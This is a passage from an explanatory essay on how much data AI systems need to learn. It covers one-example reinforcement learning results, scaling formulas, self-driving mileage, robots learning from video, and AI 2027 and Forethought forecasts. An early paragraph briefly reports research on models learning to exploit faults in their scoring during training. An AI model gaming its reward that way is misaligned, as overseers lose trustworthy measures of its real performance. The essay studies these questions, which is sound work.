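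A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in a training step of 1,024 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is 0.1%, and it will typically go through hundreds of steps before it has a success to reinforce. Expert examples can raise the initial success rate enough for the model to learn from practice.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports this problem in an experiment with randomly generated calculations. When the only feedback was right or wrong, the model was rewarded so rarely that training became unstable. The same limit applies to cheating. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable scoring, notes that a model can't learn to exploit a scoring fault if it never produces answers that trigger the fault.

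Practice may also add less than it seems to. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both got many attempts. The paper concludes that the original models could already produce the successful lines of reasoning, and that training only made them more frequent. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ones. This fits Patel's account, in which someone else has to supply any skill the model lacks.

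The limit may not be absolute. In the experiment with random calculations, a Qwen model that received correct rewards later beat the best of 16 attempts by an earlier version of itself, although a Llama model didn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues that a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. That is plausible, because success on easy problems could help a model solve slightly harder ones. But someone has to write the easy problems, which takes more work in law than in arithmetic.

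### One problem, a million attempts

Some experiments seem to show the opposite of what Patel describes. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem, and it improved as much as it did when trained on 1,209 problems.

One of the problems that worked well involves the wind's pressure on a sail, which is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the speed that produces 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7 miles per hour.

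The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the model made eight attempts at each copy. They then tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 other maths problems.

| What the researchers did | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% |
| Trained on 1,209 problems | 73.6% |
| Trained on one geometry problem | 73.6% |
| Trained on the sail problem | 72.8% |
| Trained on the sail problem, rewarding any answer in the right format | 65.4% |
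| Trained on the sail problem with 929,725 as the "right" answer | 64.4% at best |
| Put the sail problem and a worked answer in the prompt, without training | 59.0% |

Within 100 steps, the model was solving the sail problem it trained on almost every time, but its test scores kept rising long after that. By the end, its answers to the sail problem were multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to the test problems were still readable. It had attempted that one training problem well over a million times, so it needed hardly any outside data but far more practice than a student would.

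Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, extended the method to other subjects. They had strong models write problems that combined several sciences, and chose one that asks how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this single problem, using about 287,000 attempts. Its average score across mathematics, the sciences, engineering and other subjects rose from 6.4% to 30.8%. Training on a large set of maths problems instead raised the score to only 19.5%, and training on a carefully selected subset of them raised it to 25.0%.

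### A new skill or an old one

A single problem can't contain much of mathematics, let alone biology, so the model must already have had most of these abilities. The details of the experiments confirm this.

Before training, the original Qwen model could nearly solve the sail problem, answering 12.7 in 58% of 128 attempts (the answer key's 12.8 is slightly wrong). It had more serious trouble finishing its answers. It put a final answer in the required format on only 60% of the test problems, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Rewarding the model for any answer in the right format, correct or not, produced four fifths of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the gain across six tests. Wang and colleagues think the rest may be a real improvement in reasoning.

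The model's improvement is even harder to attribute to teaching in the version with 929,725 as the answer, because the model never produced that number and so never received a reward. It apparently improved because the training procedure also encouraged varied responses, which may have helped it become less repetitive. The least useful problem the researchers tried was too hard for the model. It added 9 points to the score, while most of the others added about 30 or more.

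The DNA problem also contains a mistake. The researchers give the answer as 2, but it should be 3, because by the problem's figures the bonds need 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply only about 598.5. This would be a serious flaw if the problem were meant to teach chemistry.

Li and colleagues also trained the model on one ordinary geometry problem. Its biology score rose from 5.1% to 55.1%, while its maths score fell from 20.4% to 15.5%. Many of the test questions are multiple choice with about ten options, so the original 5.1% is worse than guessing. The model was probably failing to give usable answers. Simply putting a different maths problem in the prompt raised the biology score to 40.3%.

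Training can even help when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised another Qwen model's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Qwen may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found similar memorisation in a newer Qwen model, but not in Llama or OLMo. Alternatively, a technical feature of the training may amplify whatever the model already tends to do, such as solving problems by writing code. *Checking the Checkers* leaves open which explanation is right, but under either one the model had the ability before training.

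*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can do without feedback on which answers are right. In one test, the researchers replaced the maths question with random tokens. The effect of training depended heavily on whether they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, which suggests that the instruction can bring out useful behavior even when there is nothing to solve.

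*Reasoning or Memorization?* found that on randomly generated calculations, where memorisation can't help, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and that rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

These experiments show that one example can bring out a skill the model gained in pretraining, but not that it can teach a new one. They support the optimistic view only where a field draws on abilities the model already has. They also complicate Patel's argument, because some of the expert data that companies buy may also be bringing out existing skills. A model that has seen thousands of securities filings might need only a little training to write one properly, but much more to learn which risks a careful lawyer would mention.

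### Whether larger models would close the gap

Models might need so much data because they are too small. On Patel's figures, the brain has about 20 times as many connections as the largest models have parameters, and larger models do learn more from each token. Researchers at DeepMind measured this effect in 2022 by training language models of many sizes, including one called Chinchilla. They summarised the results in a formula:

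$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^a}+\frac{B}{D^b}$$

- $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- $A$ and $B$ set the size of the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data.
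- $a$ and $b$ determine how fast those penalties shrink. The published values are 0.34 and 0.28.

The two penalties are separate terms, so adding parameters can remove the first but does nothing to the second.

To find out how much data this could save, start from a model that makes the best use of its computing budget. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when

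$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a}=b\,\frac{B}{D^b}$$

because otherwise the developer could reduce the loss by trading some parameters for data or the other way round. At this point the parameter penalty is $0.28/0.34$, or about 0.82, times the data penalty.

Say the data penalty is 0.20 and the parameter penalty 0.165. With unlimited parameters the second disappears, and the data penalty can grow to 0.365, or 1.82 times its old size, before the loss is any worse. Call the smaller amount of data $D'$. Then

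$$\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}=1.82^{\,3.57}\approx 8.5$$

An infinitely large model would therefore need about 8.5 times less data, which is close to Patel's figure of about 10. The exact exponents don't matter much. If both were 0.35, the factor would be about 7. Both would have to be as low as 0.1 for the factor to reach 1,000.

The starting point matters more. Developers often train a fairly small model on much more text than the formula's recommended amount, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has had ten times the recommended data for its size, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 29. On this formula, size alone can't reduce the data needed to a human level, because ten trillion tokens would fall only to about 350 billion, over 1,700 times as much language as Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood.

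But the calculation holds the loss fixed, and people probably never reach a large model's loss. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict text better than people do, although people are far more capable at most tasks. The amount of data needed to reach a given loss may therefore be a poor guide to the amount needed for human-like competence. The formula also describes models trained in one way, mostly with a single pass through the text. Patel himself concludes that people are on a different curve, which leaves open whether another training method could put a machine on it.

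### Gwern's catapulting hypothesis

Gwern's essay proposes such a method and labels it speculative. It starts from grokking, an effect researchers discovered in small networks learning simple arithmetic. The network first memorises all its training problems and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, with constant pressure to keep the parameters small, the network sometimes switches to a general rule and begins to solve new problems correctly.

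Gwern suspects that current language models are stuck in the first phase. They have so much text that they can do well by memorising facts and shortcuts, and the usual training procedure settles for that. People remember far less of what they read but generalise better. The essay suggests imitating this in four ways:

1. Build a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion.
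2. Train it on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible.
3. Repeatedly raise the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to very high levels and lower it again. The large adjustments are supposed to throw ("catapult") the network out of solutions based on memorisation.
4. Keep going when the results look poor, because the benefits would appear only near the end.

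If the method worked, it would largely close the gap in language data, since a child hears roughly 100 million words. It would also take less computation than it sounds. One pass through that much text with 100 trillion parameters takes about $8\times10^{22}$ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or four times the computation used for talkie. A thousand passes would be a very large training run, though, and the parameters alone would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each.

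Gwern says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on this kind of learning-rate schedule in large models, but suggests cheaper tests on small ones. Researchers could look for a schedule that teaches a small model true arithmetic much faster than ordinary fine-tuning does, measuring progress only on the hardest problems because memorised tricks work well on the easy ones. They could also check whether a small image network trained this way becomes harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture, which Gwern says few other theories predict.

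Until someone runs these tests, the hypothesis shows only that the Chinchilla formula isn't definitive. The single-example experiments don't support the hypothesis, even though the model's test scores kept rising after it had mastered its one training problem. Grokking depends heavily on a penalty for large parameters, and the results hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed that penalty.

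### Getting more from the same text

Other methods have already measurably reduced the data needed for training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) is about how to train a model when text is limited but computing power isn't. Its best recipe makes many passes through the same text, uses larger models with stronger safeguards against memorisation, and combines the predictions of several separately trained models. At 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a human upbringing, the researchers extrapolated that with unlimited computing power this recipe would match the standard one using 5.17 times less data. Using the result doesn't require running an enormous system, because a single model trained to imitate the combined ones kept 83% of the benefit of combining them at an eighth of the size.

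The paper's result for mathematics is more relevant to professional skills. When the researchers continued a model's pretraining on mathematical text, their methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as the ordinary approach. The same factor would reduce 5,000 repair sessions to fewer than 300, about as many as a programmer completes in a few months. It may not carry over to repair sessions, but it suggests that models now use some of the data for each skill only because their training is wasteful. The savings also can't simply be multiplied by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula, because some of the savings come from using larger models.

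In 2025, Yang and colleagues tried another approach, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. The method first finds pairs of documents on related subjects in the training text. A model learns to write the second document of each pair from the first, which requires it to work out what the two have in common. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the developer adds them to the training text. The researchers tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. On question answering, it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. No stronger model wrote the new documents, so the extra learning came from connections between documents that ordinary training had missed.

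Lee and colleagues first trained a model on moving grid patterns that contained no text, which prepared it for language better than ten times as many tokens of web text did. The patterns came from cellular automata, in which every square of a grid repeatedly changes according to a rule about its neighbours. The researchers used a file-compression program to filter out patterns that were trivially regular or close to noise. Training on the patterns first lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, by up to 6% compared with training from scratch.

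Most of the gain came from the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. It mostly disappeared when the researchers reset these layers to random values after the first stage. Training on the patterns had probably taught the model to infer a hidden rule from the preceding tokens and keep applying it, which is useful for following a story, a proof or a program.

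This weakens the objection's premise that priors come from earlier experience or from evolution. The model acquired a useful prior from data that a computer can generate in any quantity and that contains no information about the world. People still chose the kind of rule and the filter, but they didn't need to know anything about the fields the model would study later. A developer could therefore improve a system's preparation for unfamiliar fields without collecting data from any of them. But the improvement so far is small, and it doesn't supply the facts and conventions of a profession. Lee and colleagues tested the approach on web text, mathematics and code, all of which are available in bulk.

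## Learning to drive and to handle objects

People who think machines learn inefficiently often point out that a teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours of practice, while self-driving companies have logged hundreds of millions of miles, and in one case billions. The size of this gap depends almost entirely on what counts as experience for the teenager and for the machine.

### Lessons, childhoods and fleets

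A sixteen-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours. According to Knoche, Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, had covered about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion miles with a system that drives while a person watches the road, ready to take over.

Waymo's total has since grown to 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, with about 50 million more each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate it would reach about 370 million by the end of the year.

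The table converts miles to hours by assuming a speed of 30 miles an hour. In slow city traffic the true speed could be half that, which would double the hours.

| Machine's experience | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 200 million driverless miles | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Waymo, 271.3 million driverless miles | 9 million | 450,000 times | 97 times |
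| Tesla, 10 billion supervised miles | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Counting the teenager's childhood as experience reduces each ratio by a factor of more than 4,000. Much of that childhood has nothing to do with driving, but by her first lesson she can already judge how fast a lorry is approaching, read a sign and guess that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road. If we count only her time as a passenger, at an hour a day, she has about 5,800 hours of experience, and Waymo's 200 million miles amount to about 1,100 times as much.

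### What a mile is worth

Miles driven are a poor measure of training data. Waymo's cars covered these miles with nobody at the wheel, so the system must have been fairly competent before it drove most of them. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, when it had driven around 20 million miles. That is about seven childhoods, a tenth of the figure in the table.

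Later mileage mostly reflects fleet size. Tesla said in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, about a year and a half after the service began. By then Tesla had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced tracker, and its customers had already driven billions of supervised miles, so the total doesn't mean its system learned six times as fast as Waymo's. Tesla didn't make clear whether the 10 million included miles with a supervisor.

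Road mileage can also understate the training data, because both companies also train their systems inside world models. Knoche says that Waymo's world model generates artificial camera images and lidar readings (distances measured by laser), and that its driving system has practised in it for billions of miles. At the assumed speed, each billion miles adds as much time as another 360 childhoods.

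A teenager and a self-driving car also get different information from each mile. The teenager relies on two eyes, while Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that full autonomy requires several kinds of sensor, not just cameras.

The two learners don't reach the same standard, either. El Español reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human rate is about one such crash every 265,000 miles. Thirty hours of lessons cover about 900 miles, far too few to show whether a teenager is anywhere near as safe as the average driver, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. A fair comparison would count the miles a machine needs before it drives as well as someone who has just passed her test.

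Yet Waymo's cars still make mistakes that most new drivers would avoid. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction zone in California. The next day, on a San Francisco freeway, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега reports in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones, and that the company suspended freeway rides in every market.

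By then the fleet had probably driven well over 300 million miles. Such situations are so rare that even an enormous number of miles may include few examples of each. A teenager may not meet one in her driving lessons either, but she already knows what the road workers and police officers are doing there. General experience seems to help more in these situations than a lot of additional driving would.

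### Starting in a new city

A system that has learned to drive in one city should need less data in the next, and the pace of Waymo's expansion is consistent with that. On 1 September 2026, Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its commercial driverless service to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In a single week in late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

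Waymo still prepares each place before offering paid rides there. According to El Español, people drive the cars to map the streets, and specialists test the system. Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

The size of the area served and the launch date don't show how many miles of new driving data the system needed. Permits, garages and vehicles can delay a launch even if the software is ready, and some of the test driving may check the system rather than train it. Someone who learned to drive in Tampa can rent a car at the Denver airport and drive away. Waymo's cars evidently transfer most of their skill from city to city, but they get more local preparation than that driver does.

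### Eighteen years of experience, then thirty hours of driving

Byrnes describes a thought experiment in which the machine, too, gets years of general experience before it learns to drive. Any general learning algorithm that exists today could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books, and then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He argues that if any existing algorithm could then drive as well as a person, somebody would have used it already, because this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

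Knoche replies that the computer in the car is a major obstacle. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which at half a byte per parameter can hold at most 32 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. The brain has around 150 trillion connections, nearly 5,000 times as many, although nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one connection.

Smaller networks need more data, so network size could explain some of the gap. If the Chinchilla formula for text also held for driving, a network of unlimited size could match one trained on 100 times the recommended data for its size while using about 140 times less data. That reduction would account for a tiny part of the 330,000-fold gap between Waymo's miles and a teenager's lessons, but for more than all of the 70-fold gap between Waymo's miles and the teenager's childhood experience.

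Knoche estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games in two hours, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. This larger version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's car computer. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, or 530,000 miles at the assumed speed. That is less than a fifth of the teenager's waking hours and about 1/400 of Waymo's 200 million miles.

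It is also nearly 600 times as long as Byrnes's 30 hours, and all of it is driving. Even if Knoche is right, his system would show only that a large network can learn to drive from a moderate amount of in-domain data. Byrnes is asking whether a system can use general experience to learn a new skill from very little in-domain data, which is much closer to the optimist's claim about unfamiliar fields. The ideas Knoche admits are missing matter most for this ability, especially those for training a world model that transfers to new tasks and keeps learning.

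The size of the car's computer also explains why nobody sells such a system better than it explains why no laboratory has demonstrated one, because researchers could run the network in a data centre and connect it to a simulator or to a car on a closed track. A thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer is 16 terabytes, about as much as in 14 of the eight-chip servers that Knoche gives as typical for running a leading language model. Running the network is therefore feasible, though training it might be too expensive.

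Byrnes's own evidence is not very strong, because few people have a reason to pay for 18 simulated years of childhood to get a novice driver. One successful system would refute his claim, but confirming it would be hard because a critic could always blame a failure on the wrong videos or a network that was too small.

A more modest experiment could hold the driving data at 30 hours and vary the size of the network and what it had learned before. The results would support Knoche if large networks with broad earlier experience came close to human learners, and Byrnes if performance levelled off well below that. The test would have to use a simulator or something like a driving examination, because measuring crash rates takes too long. At the human rate, ten injury crashes would take about 2.7 million miles of driving, five times as far as Knoche's system would drive in training.

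### A robot that copies one video

Researchers have tried something similar with robot arms, giving them a lot of practice and then a single lesson. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a robot that watches one video of a person doing a task and then attempts the task without changing its parameters. The robot has two arms with simple grippers and three cameras. Learning a task takes 29 seconds on average, which is essentially the time needed to record the video.

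Copying a video is difficult because the robot moves at a different speed from the person and sees its own grippers where the video shows hands. HOST deals with this by repeating three steps:

1. It estimates how far through the demonstrated task the robot has got.
2. It looks at what the person does next and predicts what the robot's own cameras should see if the robot does the same.
3. It works out the arm movements that would produce those images, and the robot carries them out.

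Suppose the person in the video picks up a brush and sweeps crumbs into a tray. If the robot's gripper has just closed on the brush, HOST finds the corresponding moment in the video, predicts how the robot's arm will look moving the brush towards the crumbs, and calculates the movement.

To learn this, the model needed pairs of recordings that showed the same task. Chen and colleagues first made pairs from 193,462 recordings of the robot doing 229 tasks. A separate network matched the two recordings in each pair by progress through the task instead of by clock time. The researchers then added 5,847 videos of people, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. The model started from a network that had already learned to generate video.

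They tested it on tasks requiring skills that they say were absent from its training, with 20 attempts at each.

| System | Help with each new task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Best rival using instructions in words | One instruction | 17% |
| Best rival using a video | One human video | 19% |
| Best fine-tuned rival | 50 robot demonstrations | 56% |
| HOST | One human video | 62% |

The fine-tuned model needed 50 times as many demonstrations as HOST, and a person had to steer the robot arms by remote control for each one. Collecting the demonstrations and training on them took at least four hours per task. Fine-tuning also made models worse at tasks they could already do. The best fine-tuned model kept only 43% of its earlier performance on seven such tasks, while HOST, whose parameters stay fixed, lost almost none.

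As the objector would predict, HOST's efficiency depends heavily on its earlier practice. When the researchers kept the human videos but left out all the robot-to-robot pairs, it did poorly on the new tasks, and its success rose steadily as they put more of the pairs back. If each of the 193,462 recordings lasted half a minute, the model had about 1,600 hours of practice before its 29-second lesson.

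But the rival methods were trained on the same robot recordings, so training on them doesn't fully explain the result. The complete HOST method succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 21% when it received the entire video and did no matching by progress. Matching the recordings by clock time raised the 21% to 29%, and choosing the relevant part of the video by progress raised it to 45%. A better way of learning from the same data therefore nearly tripled the success rate, which supports Byrnes's view that algorithms still have a lot of room to improve.

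The tasks were new only in a limited sense. The robot had the same arms, grippers and cameras as in training, and a task with an unfamiliar tool can still consist of reaching, gripping and pulling. The video also showed the whole procedure, so the robot never had to work out what to do. Its success rate fell by only 4 percentage points with different objects and by 6 in a different setting. Chen and colleagues have not tested HOST on a robot with a substantially different body, and they note that a video doesn't show how hard to press, which matters for delicate work. HOST's new tasks were much closer to its training than driving would be for Byrnes's learner, which would get into a car after years of books and Minecraft.

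### Priors written by a language model

Giving the robot a better prior for each task can also reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. Engineers usually write these priors by hand. In *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code, to create them.

For example, how to grasp a cup depends on the gripper's position relative to the cup, not on where the cup is in the room. A network trained on two demonstrations with the cup on the left may learn to reach left. If the program expresses every position relative to the cup, the network can't make that mistake. The agent studied the demonstrations, proposed several assumptions of this kind and wrote code to build each one into a network.

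The researchers tried this on six simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg, and moved the objects to combinations or positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. With two demonstrations per task, an ordinary network succeeded 29% of the time, a network with a fixed prior about the relative positions of things 38%, and the agent's networks 90%. Even with 20 demonstrations, the network with the fixed prior reached only 56%, far below what the agent's networks achieved with two.

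The drawer task shows how the agent did it. In the demonstrations, the hand's sideways and forward movements were close to

$$4\times(\text{position of handle}-\text{position of hand})$$

The agent built this formula into the program, so the network had to learn only small corrections to it. The formula points towards the handle wherever it is, including places that no demonstration covered. The success rate rose from 75% with the agent's first design to 100%.

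However, the agent had trial results to work from as well as the two demonstrations. It submitted three designs for each task, received their results on practice layouts with the objects moved, and then wrote a fourth. The researchers kept whichever design did best on those layouts and tested it on fresh ones. The first design, written before the agent had any results, was 18 to 23 percentage points better than the fixed prior, or somewhere between 56% and 60% with two demonstrations. The rest of the improvement depended on trial runs under changed conditions, which are in-domain data even though they need no demonstrator. Such trials are easy to run in a simulator but could be slow and destructive on a real robot.

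The tasks were also very close to those in the demonstrations. The robot opened the same drawer in a different place, and the simulator supplied the position of every object, so the robot didn't have to recognise objects in a picture.

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave the agent twelve demonstrations of each of five longer tasks, which it split into reusable skills. It then solved 8 of 16 tasks that required skipping or reordering skills, or using one from an unfamiliar starting point. When the researchers hid the descriptions of each skill's assumptions, it solved only 3. In one task, the agent had to put a full container back without pouring out the contents. The demonstrations showed only empty containers being put back, but the agent read that the skill took no account of the contents, correctly inferred that it would work on a full container, and finished the task in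 two steps.

This complicates the objector's premise that priors come from earlier experience. The agent's prior did, but that experience was its language model's training on text and code, not practice moving a robot's arm. The agent turned general knowledge of geometry and programming into a specific prior for opening a drawer. A system that can do this might prepare itself for many fields, as long as it understands the structure of each well enough to write it down. For driving, someone would have to write down what a flagman's wave means, which is much harder than writing down the position of a handle.

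### Practising the mistakes

A good prior doesn't help with situations that the examples leave out. In the longer tasks, the agent's robot often failed after dropping an object or pushing a drawer shut. None of the demonstrations showed a recovery, and the robot had no skill for looking for objects it had lost.

In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a real robot collect the missing examples itself. People first demonstrate the whole task and separately teach each short skill it needs, such as grasping or sweeping. While the robot attempts the task, one network monitors it for signs that it is about to fail. A general AI model then identifies which stage needs repair, and the robot switches to the skill for that stage, starting from wherever it is. If the repair works and the robot finishes the task, only the repair, not the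 failed movements before it, becomes a training example.

The robot improved over repeated rounds at stacking cubes, putting tape in a drawer, making coffee and sweeping up blocks. At the start, it had failed every attempt at one of these tasks. Demonstrations of skills from earlier tasks also reduced how much new teaching it needed for another task, as they would for Baxter's learner. A robot can therefore obtain some of its own in-domain data, which the optimist's argument requires. But it can practise only repairs within its existing skills, each attempt takes real time, and a person has to reset the scene afterwards.

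## Forecasts that rely on fast learning: AI 2027 and the data bottleneck debate

A robot that practises its own repairs has to wait for each attempt to finish. Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress hold only if these waits hardly matter.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025. In the scenario, an American company automates its programming and then the rest of its AI research. About a year after the first step, the company has a superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A system built mainly to do AI research therefore has to master law, medicine and every other cognitive field within months.

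### From AI research to everything else

The team also published a forecast of how long each stage would take. They estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, collects the median estimates. The last column below divides the human time by the speed-up at the start of each stage, which overstates how long the stage would take because the speed-up grows during it.

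| Stage | Human researchers alone | Speed-up at the start | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | 4.6 months |

In the last stage, the system gets further ahead in AI research and extends that lead to all other cognitive work. The forecast treats the second part as about a third of the stage. If the difficulty is spread evenly, a system moves from one field to all of them in about a month and a half at 250 times human speed.

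The forecast's reason was that many AI research skills would transfer. A reader objected that such an important step needed more argument. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, gave two reasons in a forum reply quoted in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. First, a system that becomes superhuman at long and varied projects must have learned planning and persistence, which should be useful in most other fields. Second, AIs that learn from less data than people do "can pick up whatever domain knowledge they need" soon after they start a new task. Lifland agreed that the team hadn't justified this thoroughly and said they hadn't got around to it.

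Lifland's second reason summarizes the optimist's argument. The forecast depends on it because planning skills don't include the facts of a field. For example, an excellent planner who has never worked in a hospital doesn't know which forms the pharmacy will reject.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland expects planning skills to be general because noticing mistakes and making better plans helps with many kinds of task and many steps within each one. He thinks a system that can do a project that would take a person 100 years needs few extra skills for a 500-year project, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate skills. This is a reasonable argument that planning skills transfer, but it doesn't show that a system can learn the details of each field quickly.

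The step from AI research to everything else may also be smaller than it looks, because AI research is very broad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the critique, thought a superhuman AI researcher would need to be better than people at basically everything except vision, though he later said his phrase "has to" was a bit strong. But if so, according to the follow-up to the critique, the company has to build something close to a general superhuman system before a superhuman AI researcher can help it.

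### Whether inefficient learners can invent efficient learning

AI systems in the AI 2027 scenario start that year about as data-efficient as the models of early 2025 and become superhumanly data-efficient by the end of it. The scenario itself gives a figure for compute efficiency instead: in October 2027, after research by AI systems has narrowed the gap, AI is still about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain. The team had planned to write about data efficiency there but had trouble choosing a good definition.

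So the forecast assumes systems that learn inefficiently will do the research that makes learning efficient. Patel treats whether they can do this as an open question.

Kokotajlo gives some reasons to think so in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by the same team. He considers data efficiency one of the two most plausible limitations of current methods (the other is continual learning on the job), and he wouldn't be surprised if progress so far covered only a small fraction of the way to human level. But he isn't sure that automating AI research requires either. Much larger versions of existing systems, trained on longer and more varied practice tasks, might do nearly all of the research. A company could also collect what every deployed copy of its model learns, which might make up for how little each copy learns from a single example.

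One commenter on Forethought's article about data bottlenecks doubts that this would be enough. Researchers need good judgement about which experiments are worth running, and must keep updating it as the field changes. If that requires learning a lot from a few results, progress might not accelerate by itself until AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency.

The AI Futures Model gives this kind of judgement, which the team calls research taste, a central role. Lifland explains the feedback loop to AXRP using two numbers. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software and $R$ the total research done so far. A tenfold gain in $S$ multiplies the research done per month by $10^m$, because better AI chooses better experiments. But each tenfold gain also requires $10^\beta$ times as much total research as the previous one, because ideas get harder to find. It follows that

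$$\text{research per month}\;\propto\; S^{m}\;\propto\; R^{\,m/\beta}$$

If $m$ is greater than $\beta$, research per month grows faster than the total, and progress accelerates. If $m$ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

With Lifland's median settings, if only AI's judgement improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. The full model also includes better coding and more computing power, so progress can still be fast in the other cases.

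Neither number covers data from other fields. The AI Futures Project calls the model's conversion from skill at AI research to general ability very rough. The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland set his own median for fully automated coding at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for data bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

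In the interview, Lifland gave 2035 as his median for AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task, and 2030 as Kokotajlo's. These dates are later than the scenario's, but mostly for other reasons. The team had overestimated how much partly automated research would speed up progress.

### Forethought's argument

Forethought defends the claim in much more detail. Its argument has four steps:

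1. AI companies improve their systems until AI alone would make about as much research progress as a company's human researchers alone.
2. AI research then accelerates inside a data centre, without much new data from outside.
3. This research produces a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person.
4. Companies collect data on real jobs within months, and AI learns most of them.

Forethought thinks data is most likely to cause a serious delay at the first step. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data that demonstrates good research judgement. Companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the work. Mechanize, a start-up that builds such tasks, says an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. If AI research involves thousands of separate skills, covering them all could take a long time.

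The argument for the second step is that better software gets the same results from less computation and less data, and that researchers can run more experiments without more data by reusing what they have. This is convincing about the quantity of data, but Forethought accepts that problems with data quality and coverage would slow the work down.

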